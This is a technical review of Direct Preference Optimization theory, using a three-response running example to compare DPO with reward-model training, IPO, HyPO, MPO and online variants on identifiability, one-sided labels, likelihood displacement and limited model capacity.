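DPO finds the best policy when the comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, so they leave out almost all the responses a model could produce. The DPO loss then has many minimisers, and some of them put most of their probability on responses that nobody has judged.

### One ratio, three probabilities

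Suppose labelers in the running example compare A with B but never see C. With β = 1, the policy affects the DPO loss only through the difference between the log-ratio rewards of B and A:

log( π(B)/0.25 ) − log( π(A)/0.5 ) = log( 2π(B)/π(A) )

People prefer B two times in three, so the loss is lowest when this difference is ln 2, which means that π(B) = π(A). If A and B each have probability t, the policy is (t, t, 1 − 2t). Every such policy with t between 0 and 0.5 has the lowest possible loss, 0.637.

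| Policy (A, B, C) | Log-ratio rewards | C's reward if A's is 0 | Penalised score under the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | −0.105, 0.588, −0.916 | −0.811 | 0.366 |
| 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | −0.288, 0.405, 0 | 0.288 | 0.664 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.916, −0.223, 0.875 | 1.792 | 0.916 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | −3.912, −3.219, 1.366 | 5.278 | 0.495 |

The third policy is the best, but the data give no reason to choose it over the others. The last policy almost always gives C, the response nobody has judged. If C's true reward were −100, this policy's average reward would be about −98.

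Normalisation still selects one log-ratio reward from each class. But the rows belong to different classes, because C's reward relative to A's differs between them. Normalisation does not determine which class is correct.

### The same choice with a reward model

An explicit reward model has the same freedom. It can fit the comparisons perfectly with rewards of (0, 0.693, c) for any number c. Penalised training then gives C a probability of

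exp(c) / ( exp(c) + 4 )

which is 0.6 for c = 1.792 and 0.98 for c = 5.278. Each value of c leads to one of the policies (t, t, 1 − 2t). Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, prove that this correspondence holds for any loss on reward differences, not just the logistic one. A policy that minimises the loss is also the best penalised policy for some reward function that minimises it.

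In practice, a reward network trained on A and B will still output some score for C, and a language model trained on them will still give C some probability. These values depend on how the network generalises, and the comparisons provide no way to check them.

A reward model does make it easier to limit the damage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores during reinforcement learning. If all scores lie between −R' and R', the best penalised policy satisfies

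KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≤ 2R'/β

This is because the best policy must score at least as well as the reference, which has no penalty. The best policy's average reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R', so its penalty can be at most 2R'.

The formula for the best policy also limits the probability of each response. It multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, which is at most exp(2R'/β). For R' = 2 and β = 1, this factor is at most about 55, so a response with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most about one in 18,000. The DPO loss has no such limit, so a policy could give that response a probability of 0.98 and still have the lowest possible loss, as long as the ratio between A and B is right.

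The limit weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the one-in-a-million response could end up with nearly all the probability. The limit also doesn't much constrain the probability of a response that the reference often produces. In the example, the reference gives C a probability of 0.25. With R' = 2 and β = 1, reward scores that fit the comparisons could give it any probability from 0.9% to 93%.

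### Coverage

Song and colleagues use the idea of coverage to compare DPO with online reinforcement learning, which samples from the policy during training. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference. Global coverage means that some constant C_glo satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

for every possible policy and every response. A policy can put all its probability on one response, so every response needs a reference probability of at least 1/C_glo. In the running example, C_glo is 4. Local coverage is a weaker condition that requires such a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

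Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference. The main results are:

- With global coverage, DPO's penalised score falls short of the best by at most a multiple of C_glo · √ε.
- Without global coverage, a policy can meet the same accuracy condition and have a penalised score of minus infinity.
- With bounded reward scores, online training falls short by at most a multiple of C_loc · √ε, where C_loc is the bound for policies within a KL divergence of 2R'/β.

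The proof of the second result uses three responses, one of which has zero probability under the reference. If a policy's log-ratios for the other two are slightly too low, the leftover probability goes to the third response, and any probability there makes the KL divergence infinite.

Real language models never give a response exactly zero probability, so they technically have global coverage. But with about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so C_glo is at least 10⁴⁷⁰ and the guarantee for DPO is useless. The local constant can be large too. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can still make an individual response exponentially more probable.

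In the theorem, the online advantage comes from bounded scores and from a KL penalty that applies to every response the policy produces. Raheja and Pochhi instead attribute the advantage to exploration, since online methods generate their own responses and can discover good ones that the dataset lacks. The theorem does not depend on exploration, because the reward model is trained on the same fixed comparisons as DPO. Sampling C during training therefore provides no new judgement of C.

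According to Tang and colleagues, DPO and similar offline losses contain, near the reference, a penalty proportional to ½ρ², averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Here ρ is the difference between two responses' log-ratios before multiplying by β. The gradient of the KL penalty has the same form as the gradient of this offline penalty, but it averages over responses from the current policy. In the example, ρ is always ln 2, so the offline penalty is 0.24 for every policy (t, t, 1 − 2t), while the KL divergence of these policies ranges from 0.044 to almost 1.386.

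In a summarization experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the two penalties rose together when β was large and the policy stayed near the reference. When β was small, the penalties were much less closely related.

### Conditions for a unique minimiser

Several papers state when the minimiser is unique, and they blame its failure on different things.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduce identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

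E[ ( ρ − 1/(2τ) )² ]

Here ρ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and τ plays the role of β. Their Theorem 2 shows that, with unlimited data, IPO has a unique minimiser if the dataset and the reference policy contain the same set of possible responses and the policy uses only these. The loss is quadratic in the scores that enter the policy's softmax, and it stays constant only when all the scores change by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Their appendix gives a counterexample with three responses, only two of which appear in the comparisons. IPO then has infinitely many minimisers, as DPO does in the running example.

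*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contains the corresponding theorem for DPO. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes and every response has some chance of entering the data, the best penalised policy is the only minimiser of the DPO loss. (The theorem's statement refers to offline IPO, but the proof is about DPO.) If some responses cannot appear, multiplying the probabilities of all the others by any positive number below one and giving the remainder to the missing responses leaves the loss unchanged. In the example, multiplying the first two probabilities by 0.05 turns (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) into (0.01, 0.01, 0.98).

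Both theorems assume that the two responses in a pair are independent samples, so any two responses can be paired. If developers choose the pairs themselves, a chain of comparisons must still link every response to every other.

Jiang and colleagues' common-factor argument also applies to IPO and motivates their own method, Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO). They say that data almost always provide too few constraints, which is true of finite datasets. Unlimited samples from the reference policy would satisfy Calandriello and colleagues' condition, but two samples per prompt do not.

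Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, attribute DPO's multiple minimisers to the Bradley-Terry model, which does not always have a unique maximum-likelihood estimate. They argue that only one of the minimisers gives log-ratios equal to the true rewards up to a constant. But the extra minimisers are due to gaps in the data, not the loss itself. If the comparisons connect all the responses, and each response wins often enough for a finite estimate to exist, the rewards are determined up to a constant, which normalisation removes.

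In the example, an ordinary reward model can give C any score. Hong and colleagues, however, consider the Bradley-Terry model adequate for ordinary reward models and flawed only for DPO's implicit ones.

| Result | What it requires | Cause when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, IPO | The data and the reference contain the same responses | Missing responses, even with unlimited data |
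| Calandriello and colleagues, DPO | Bradley-Terry choices and a chance for every response to appear | Missing responses, even with unlimited data |
| Jiang and colleagues, DPO and IPO | Enough constraints on the probabilities | Missing responses, which every finite dataset has |
| Hong and colleagues, DPO | A unique Bradley-Terry estimate | Missing responses or connections |

### When one response wins every time

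When a response is missing from the data, many policies can minimise the loss. A different problem arises when every recorded comparison of A and B favours B. As with any response that always wins, the loss keeps falling as B's reward rises further above A's, so no finite rewards minimise it.

One-sided labels are common. In the example, people prefer B with probability 2/3, so B wins three out of three comparisons about 30% of the time. A pair with a single label is always one-sided.

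Azar and colleagues show that β then loses its restraining effect. The reward gap is β times the difference in log-ratios, so an infinite gap needs an infinite difference whatever β is. β still matters if training stops early. The table shows how much the policy must multiply the reference's odds of B against A to predict B's victory with a given probability:

| Predicted probability that B wins | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
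|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 9 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 0.99 | 1.6 | 99 | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.999 | 2.0 | 999 | 9.9 × 10²⁹ |

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference at any given loss, but every column grows without limit if training continues.

An explicit reward model has the same infinite optimum. Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because developers regularise it, so it underfits and its scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

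IPO's squared loss is smallest at a finite gap between the log-probabilities of two responses. If one of the two always wins and the reference gives them equal probability, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 for τ = 10, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1. DPO moves the winner's probability towards 1 in each case.

Azar and colleagues tested this with three actions and a dataset containing each pair once. The first action beat both others, and the second beat the third. They trained a softmax policy for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. For every τ, DPO converged to always choosing the first action, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased.

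Their other three-action test has an apparent error. They report that under DPO, the probability of an action that never wins falls to zero. But in the printed dataset, the other two actions each beat the other once, and the third is never compared with either. Neither loss would then push the third action's score up or down, and a policy that started uniform would stay roughly uniform. The reported result makes sense if the third action lost a comparison.

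Tang and colleagues extend the distinction to other losses. Logistic and exponential losses keep pushing the winner up, with decreasing force, while the hinge loss eventually stops pushing and the squared loss pushes back. Tang and colleagues consider the logistic and exponential losses reasonably well behaved in practice because preferences are almost never deterministic. That is true of people's underlying preferences, but a dataset with one label per pair still looks deterministic.

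### Preferred responses that become less probable

DPO sometimes makes even the preferred response less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

A fall in a response's probability is not always a mistake. In the running example, even the best policy makes B slightly less probable than the reference does, because it makes C more probable. Song and colleagues argue that such a fall is desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the model correctly generalises to a better one. They illustrate this with a policy whose scores are a linear function of features.

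The running example can show both outcomes. Suppose one weight, w, controls the whole policy. Training adds w times a feature to each response's softmax score, where the feature is 0 for A, 1 for B and k for C. Comparisons of A with B set w to ln 2, and C's probability then depends on k:

| C's feature, k | Policy after training (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.444, 0.444, 0.111 |
| 2.585 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
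| 6 | 0.029, 0.029, 0.941 |

The middle row shows the best policy, because C's feature matches its true reward. In the last row, C dominates although nobody has compared it with any other response.

If each response has its own adjustable score, gradient descent raises B's score, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. The final probabilities of A, B and C are 0.369, 0.369 and 0.261, so B becomes more probable and C barely gains. Large shifts towards responses outside the data are therefore likely to come from weights that several responses share.

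*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports a harmful case. The researchers used DPO to train two chat models on pairs of model-generated responses to prompts that included unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected response were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

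The preferred refusals had become less probable, and the models complied with some requests they had previously refused. Similarly, in a simpler experiment in the same paper, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply when the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never".

In the running example, A and B are refusals and C is a compliant answer. Knowing which refusal people prefer does not show whether they would prefer compliance to both. We could find out by comparing a refusal with a compliant answer.

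### What the remedies fix

The proposed remedies remove different freedoms. The table applies four of them to the example, first with C missing and then with B winning every comparison with A:

| Change to DPO | C is missing | B always beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | C can still have any probability | The gap in log-ratios stops at 1/(2τ) |
| Supervised term on reference data | C stays at 0.25 | A keeps some probability |
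| KL penalty on fresh samples | C ends near 0.26 if the penalty is light | Removing A has a limited cost |
| Human labels on fresh samples | C's relative reward becomes identifiable | A's wins eventually appear |

#### A supervised term

MPO adds a supervised term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the data that trained the reference. If those data follow the reference's own distribution, this amounts to penalising KL( π_ref ‖ π ), the reverse of the usual direction. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so the supervised term alone determines C's share, setting it to the reference's 0.25 whatever the term's weight. The term also keeps A's probability from falling to zero, because the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

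This is a default for C rather than an estimate of its reward. With a light supervised term, the policy is close to (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) and scores 0.664 under the true rewards, compared with 0.916 for the best policy. But the default is safe if C turns out to be terrible. QRPO's absolute targets would set A's and B's probabilities separately, leaving C the remainder.

MPO also replaces the logistic loss. It maximises the average of π(y_w|x) / ( π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x) ), which does not require keeping a reference policy in memory. This objective too depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so MPO still needs the supervised term to determine C's probability.

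#### Fresh samples without labels

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on recorded pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the penalty. The new responses need no labels.

With a very light penalty, HyPO chooses the DPO minimiser with the smallest KL divergence. In the example this is (0.369, 0.369, 0.261), the same policy that gradient descent reaches with separate scores. C's log-ratio reward is then exactly halfway between A's and B's. The penalty is less effective against one-sided labels, because the penalty for removing A altogether need not exceed ln 2 (0.693) times its weight.

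On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, Song and colleagues trained Pythia models with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries:

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 42.2 ± 2.5% | 46.4 ± 2.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | 44.4 ± 0.4% | 50.5 ± 1.9% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO's lower KL divergence is expected because HyPO penalises it directly. Its higher win rates suggest that DPO had moved further from the reference model than was useful, although the difference in win rate for the smaller model is modest compared with the spread between seeds. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates were still below PPO's.

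They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. None of these tests separates the effect of missing responses from other benefits of a stronger penalty.

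#### Fresh samples with labels

Iterative DPO generates new pairs with the current policy, collects preferences for them and trains again. If the policy drifts towards C, C soon appears in the comparisons. Calandriello and colleagues point out that a minimiser of the offline loss may therefore no longer be a solution once the data come from the policy.

In their experiments, the labels came from a preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 92,820 human comparisons. The loss weights both possible results by the model's estimated probabilities, which avoids one-sided labels. A 2/3 preference for B counts as two-thirds of a win for B and one-third of a win for A. But if people never compared anything like C, the model's labels for C are guesses, which the policy can then learn. Only new human judgements of C would resolve the uncertainty.

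Calandriello and colleagues found that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones at summarization with a 770-million-parameter policy. They caution that their setup strongly favoured online training because the initial policy could already write good summaries.

The same experiments give some support to the squared loss. The PaLM 2 model used as the judge preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. Tang and colleagues, also testing on summarization, found much less difference between offline losses. All the losses reached similar peak performance, but the squared loss did so at β ≈ 1 and most of the others at β ≈ 10. Part of the squared loss's advantage at a fixed β may therefore be due to stronger regularisation.

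#### Energy-based training

Hong and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with an energy-based model, which gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a score, normalised over all possible responses rather than over a single pair. They prove that their model always has a unique maximum-likelihood estimate, whose log-ratios match the true rewards up to a constant. Their training method, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), approximates this model and can use ordinary preference pairs or larger sets of responses.

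A unique estimate can still be wrong. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, the probability that they prefer response A to response B doesn't depend on the reward of a third response, C, so any single value a method gives for C's reward must come from its assumptions or from other data. Hong and colleagues report that EPA consistently outperformed DPO on open benchmarks and take this as support for their theory. Those results show that EPA can train better models, but they don't test whether its rewards for unseen responses are right.

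## Limited models and the accuracy of implicit rewards

Theorem 1 guarantees that every reward class contains a log-ratio reward, but the network may be unable to represent the policy in that ratio. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt and response, so changing one probability also changes others. If the network can't represent the best policy, DPO and the two-stage procedure can produce different policies.

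### Three answers and one weight

Suppose the model in the running example has a single adjustable weight, w. Raising w favours C over A and disfavours B by the same factor, so the policy's probabilities are proportional to

( 0.5, 0.25 · e^(−w), 0.25 · e^w )

With β = 1, the log-ratio rewards for A, B and C are (0, −w, w) plus a constant. No value of w can match the true rewards, (0, 0.693, 1.792), because B and C are both better than A and the log-ratio rewards can't place both above A.

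Labelers compare all three pairs without limit, so no data are missing. The result still depends on how w is chosen:

| Choice of w | w | Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| Highest penalised score | 1.230 | 0.350, 0.051, 0.599 | 1.108 | 0.791 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.487 | 0.472, 0.145, 0.384 | 0.788 | 0.730 |
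| DPO, 98% A–B pairs, 1% each of the others | −0.622 | 0.455, 0.423, 0.122 | 0.512 | 0.420 |

In the last row, most of the data show that B beats A two times in three. To fit this, DPO must make w negative, which also halves the probability of C, the best answer. The average reward therefore falls below its level before training.

With an accurate reward model, the two-stage procedure reaches the result in the second row for any mix of pairs, because the penalised objective does not depend on that mix. The procedure also cannot score below the reference, since w = 0 is an allowed value.

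*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that the same reversal can occur with only three answers and one parameter. In its example, DPO lowers the probability of the best answer, raises that of the second best and reduces the average reward. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, so poor coverage cannot be the cause.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that a limited policy makes more rewards equivalent. When β is large and the policy stays near the reference, the best w in the example is about

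w = ( reward of C − reward of B ) / 2β

A's reward doesn't appear in this formula, so rewards from many different classes lead to the same limited policy. AuxDPO adds adjustable terms to the fitted rewards in the directions that don't affect this policy. Here, it can raise the fitted rewards of B and C together by any amount, so it fits all three preference probabilities exactly and gives w = 0.549 for any mix of pairs.

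With β = 1, this policy scores 0.740, well above 0.420 but still below 0.791. The approximation is better at β = 10, where it gives w = 0.055 and the best value is 0.059. In tests on language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. These tests are important because the theory covers only policies close to the reference, and developers often use a β as low as 0.1.

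### Four combinations of limits

The reward model can also be limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with the two-stage procedure, which they call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), for each combination of limited and unlimited models. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its penalised score under the true reward.

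The running example can illustrate all four combinations. A limited reward model or policy can only produce rewards of the form (0, −w, w), plus a constant. All pairs are equally common, except in online DPO, where people label pairs sampled from the current policy.

| Reward model | Policy | Two-stage | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Unlimited | Limited | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.791 |
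| Limited | Unlimited | 0.730 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Limited | Limited | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.791 |

**No limits.** Both methods find the best policy, as in the original DPO derivation.

When the policy is limited, the two-stage procedure learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can produce. DPO never finds a better policy and sometimes finds a worse one.

A limited reward model distorts people's preferences, and this error carries over to the policy. DPO avoids this because it has no separate reward model.

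When the reward model and the policy are both limited but can represent exactly the same rewards, the two methods give the same result. If one is more flexible than the other, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues construct examples in both directions, though the gaps can be tiny. In one example, a more flexible reward model estimates the difference between good and bad answers at twice its true size, which makes the policy overshoot, and DPO does better by less than 0.00001.

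#### What online sampling can repair

Online DPO comes close to the best limited policy in the example because C becomes more common in the samples and B becomes rare. Comparisons of A with C then dominate the loss, and w settles at about 1.19. Online DPO does not always come this close to the best limited policy.

In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, three answers have rewards of 12, 12 and 0, with a uniform reference and β = 1. The network is limited so that raising the probability of one good answer relative to the bad answer lowers the other good answer's relative probability by the same factor. The best policy within the allowed range of weights therefore favors one good answer and gives the other little probability, scoring about 9.93.

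DPO stays at the uniform policy, which scores 8. Moving in either direction would wrongly imply that people prefer one good answer to the other. It would also improve the fit for one comparison with the bad answer and worsen the fit for the other. Fresh samples from a uniform policy have the same symmetry, so online DPO ends there too.

The failure persists with PILAF, a sampling rule designed for online DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that PILAF makes the gradient of online DPO close to that of the penalised objective if the log-ratios already fit the reward differences well, but the network in the counterexample can never fit them well.

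Changing the rewards to 24, 12 and 0 breaks the symmetry, and online DPO then finds a better policy than ordinary DPO. Shi and colleagues calculated both online results numerically.

#### Tests with GPT-2

They also tested the four combinations by fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using three random seeds. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last layer block and the part that outputs the score.

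Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was limited. Online DPO won when only the reward model was limited and also when both were. The paper attributes the latter result to the reward model being the weaker of the two. These results fit the theory, but freezing layers doesn't prove that the best policy is out of reach, since it may only make training harder.

#### Preferences that no reward can fit

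A more flexible reward model does not help when people's combined preferences form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and the other from preferences that no single reward can reproduce. They extend the result to DPO.

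In their example, the first response beats the second with probability 2/3, the second beats the third with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with probability 2/3. If the model's features cannot distinguish the first response from the third, the average excess loss is about 0.057 and comes entirely from the missing distinction. With richer features, the loss is still about 0.057, but it comes entirely from the cycle in the preferences.

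Dong and colleagues argue that very rich features can be worse than moderately rich ones, and they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate representation size. But if the model can score its features in any way, it can ignore the extra detail, so richer features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. Where larger representations did worse, the likely causes are limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

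### When data are limited

A policy and a reward model may both be able to represent the right answer and still need different amounts of data to find it. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which a model outputs two tokens. The first token has d features, but only k of them affect its reward. With n comparisons, the average squared errors in reward differences have these bounds, apart from constants and smaller factors:

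- **Explicit reward model:** at most √(k · log d / n), if training uses a penalty that favours rewards with few active features.
- **DPO:** at least d/n.

The gap arises because the log-ratio of the first token includes the value of the tokens that may follow. In the earlier token example, s had a log-ratio of 0.470 although its own reward was zero. This value depends on the reference policy and can involve all d features, so a reward that depends on only a few features can require a log-ratio that depends on many.

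The theorem favours the explicit reward model only while n is below roughly d²/(k · log d). With d = 1,000 and k = 5, that is about 29,000 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Explicit reward model, upper bound | DPO, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.083 | 0.200 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

In the second row, the upper bound on the explicit model's error is larger than the lower bound on DPO's error, so the bounds do not show which method is better.

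In another GPT-2 experiment, Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and overall quality. As the amount of data fell, the explicit reward model outperformed the log-ratio reward on both labels.

### Explicit and implicit rewards on new text

The log-ratio reward is an implicit reward model, and developers can use it to rank responses as they would an explicit one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why implicit reward models often rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, even when both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss.

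They trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and using three random seeds for each. They then tested them on three kinds of data:

| Test data | Result |
|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | Explicit models usually more accurate |
| UltraFeedback responses, paraphrased or translated | Explicit models usually more accurate |
| Two mathematics datasets and one code dataset | Implicit models similar or better |

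The main comparison counts how often each kind was more accurate and treats differences within one percentage point as ties. It therefore measures how consistent the advantage was, but not its size.

#### Why paraphrases cause trouble

An explicit reward model converts a whole response into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. A paraphrase with a similar representation receives a similar reward. An implicit reward model instead adds up log-ratios for the specific tokens in the response.

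Suppose that after training, both models give B a reward 0.693 higher than A's, and the test uses paraphrases of A and B that share no tokens with the originals. If each paraphrase has the same hidden representation as its original, the explicit model's rewards for the paraphrases also differ by 0.693. The implicit model's may not, because the paraphrases' probabilities depend on the output weights for different tokens. Making B's first word more probable can even lower the probability of B's paraphrase, since the probabilities of all possible first words sum to one.

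Razin and colleagues support this explanation by analysing how rewards change during gradient descent. They also prove that, in some settings, an implicit model fails on tokens it did not see in training, while an explicit model with well-organised hidden representations succeeds.

#### Judging without generating

Another proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task. Giving a correct answer a higher reward means raising the probability of that answer, so the model might have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them.

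Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can recognise correct answers without becoming much better at producing them. Its implicit reward can be at least δ higher for every correct answer than for every incorrect one, even if the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). Suppose the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a policy that separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly could still answer correctly only about once in 45,000 attempts.

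They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard. Using Pythia-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, they obtained these results:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
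| Correct routes generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit model was slightly better at recognising valid routes even though it never produced one, so an implicit model doesn't have to learn to generate before it can judge. But a single artificial task can't show how much the difficulty of generation matters in other tasks.

#### Equal power, different generalisation

Theorem 1 implies that an unrestricted implicit reward model can represent every class of rewards that an explicit one can. Accuracy on new text, however, depends on which of these rewards training finds. Many rewards fit a finite set of comparisons equally well, and the two kinds of model generalize differently from the same comparisons to new responses. A better fit to the training data would not close the resulting gap in accuracy, just as the two Hamiltonian models differed in test accuracy despite perfect training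 accuracy.

### Omitting or changing the reference

An implicit reward also depends on using the right reference when scoring responses. If someone replaces π_ref with another policy, π₂, the score becomes

β log( π(y|x)/π₂(y|x) ) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log( π_ref(y|x)/π₂(y|x) )

The last term depends on the response, so it does not cancel from comparisons. In the running example, the trained policy is still (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), but changing the reference used for scoring changes the predicted preferences:

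| Reference used for scoring | Scores (A, B, C) | Predicted probability that B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.916, −0.223, 0.875 | 2/3 |
| None | −1.609, −1.609, −0.511 | 1/2 |
| Different: 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.223, −0.916, 0.875 | 1/3 |

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, omitting the reference had an even larger effect on Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, than on Mistral. With β = 0.1, Tulu 2's log-ratio ranked 77.3% of held-out pairs correctly, but its probability alone ranked only 46.2% correctly, worse than guessing. At β = 0.005, where the policy had moved much further from the reference, the figures were 75.0% and 68.0%. However, the model's answers had degenerated at that setting, so a very small β is not a practical way to do without the reference.

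Changing the reference before training is different, because the policy can adapt to it. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references and found that they helped only when they were compatible with the model being trained. They suspect that compatibility depends on similar architectures or pre-training data. Limited models may be part of the reason, since it may be hard for a network to reproduce the odds of a very different one.

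### Must the best policy rank preferred answers first?

The condition that Yang and colleagues set for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent, that the best policy favours the preferred response in every pair, appears in their Theorem 3.5 as a requirement on the reference:

log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )/β

For B against A in the running example, both sides equal −0.693, so the condition fails.

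#### Testing the claim on A and B

To show that DPO then has a different optimum, the proof moves the best policy slightly towards the preferred response and calculates that the DPO loss falls. However, this calculation includes only records in which the preferred response wins. In Bradley-Terry data, A beats B one time in three:

| B's log-ratio reward minus A's | Loss if B always wins | Loss if B wins 2/3 of the time |
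|---|---|---|
| 0.193 | 0.601 | 0.666 |
| 0.693 (best policy) | 0.405 | 0.637 |
| 1.193 | 0.265 | 0.663 |

With Bradley-Terry labels, the loss is lowest at the best policy, even though the stated condition fails.

The proof's calculation also works when the condition holds. The reference gives B and C equal probability, so for C against B the left side is 0 and the right side is −1.099. If C won every comparison, the loss would still fall as the policy moved past the best one towards C. One-sided labels therefore lead DPO away from the best policy whether or not the condition holds, while Bradley-Terry labels don't in either case.

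The two halves of the proof make different assumptions about the data. Yang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry probabilities to show that the methods agree when the condition holds, but use one-sided labels to show that they disagree when it fails. In their appendix, they acknowledge that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the best policy favours. They still claim that DPO pushes the preferred response up without limit, which is true only of one-sided data.

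#### Slow gradients

Yang and colleagues are right that DPO's gradients can become very weak. Suppose the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are −46.7, one standard deviation below zero in their data. With β = 0.1, the weight on the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally probable.

By the time the gradient is this small, the log-ratios already imply a 99% probability that people choose the preferred response. If the true probability is lower, the best policy comes before that point, so the small gradient doesn't keep training from reaching it. The slowdown does make it harder to reverse the reference model's ranking, but that is a different goal.

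#### The reference's ranking can survive

That goal may still be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, so even the best policy would not favour the preferred response in those pairs.

This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward difference divided by β averaged 0.20, so the difference itself averaged 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the better response 50.5% of the time at that difference. If people prefer the better response more strongly than the scores imply, the true share of violations is lower. With rewards this small, the condition mostly measures whether the reference already ranks the pair correctly.

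A more direct test made the reference worse on purpose. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40% of the data. They then used the remaining pairs to train it with DPO or with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a margin in favour of the preferred response. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Data used to worsen the reference | DPO | CPO |
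|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

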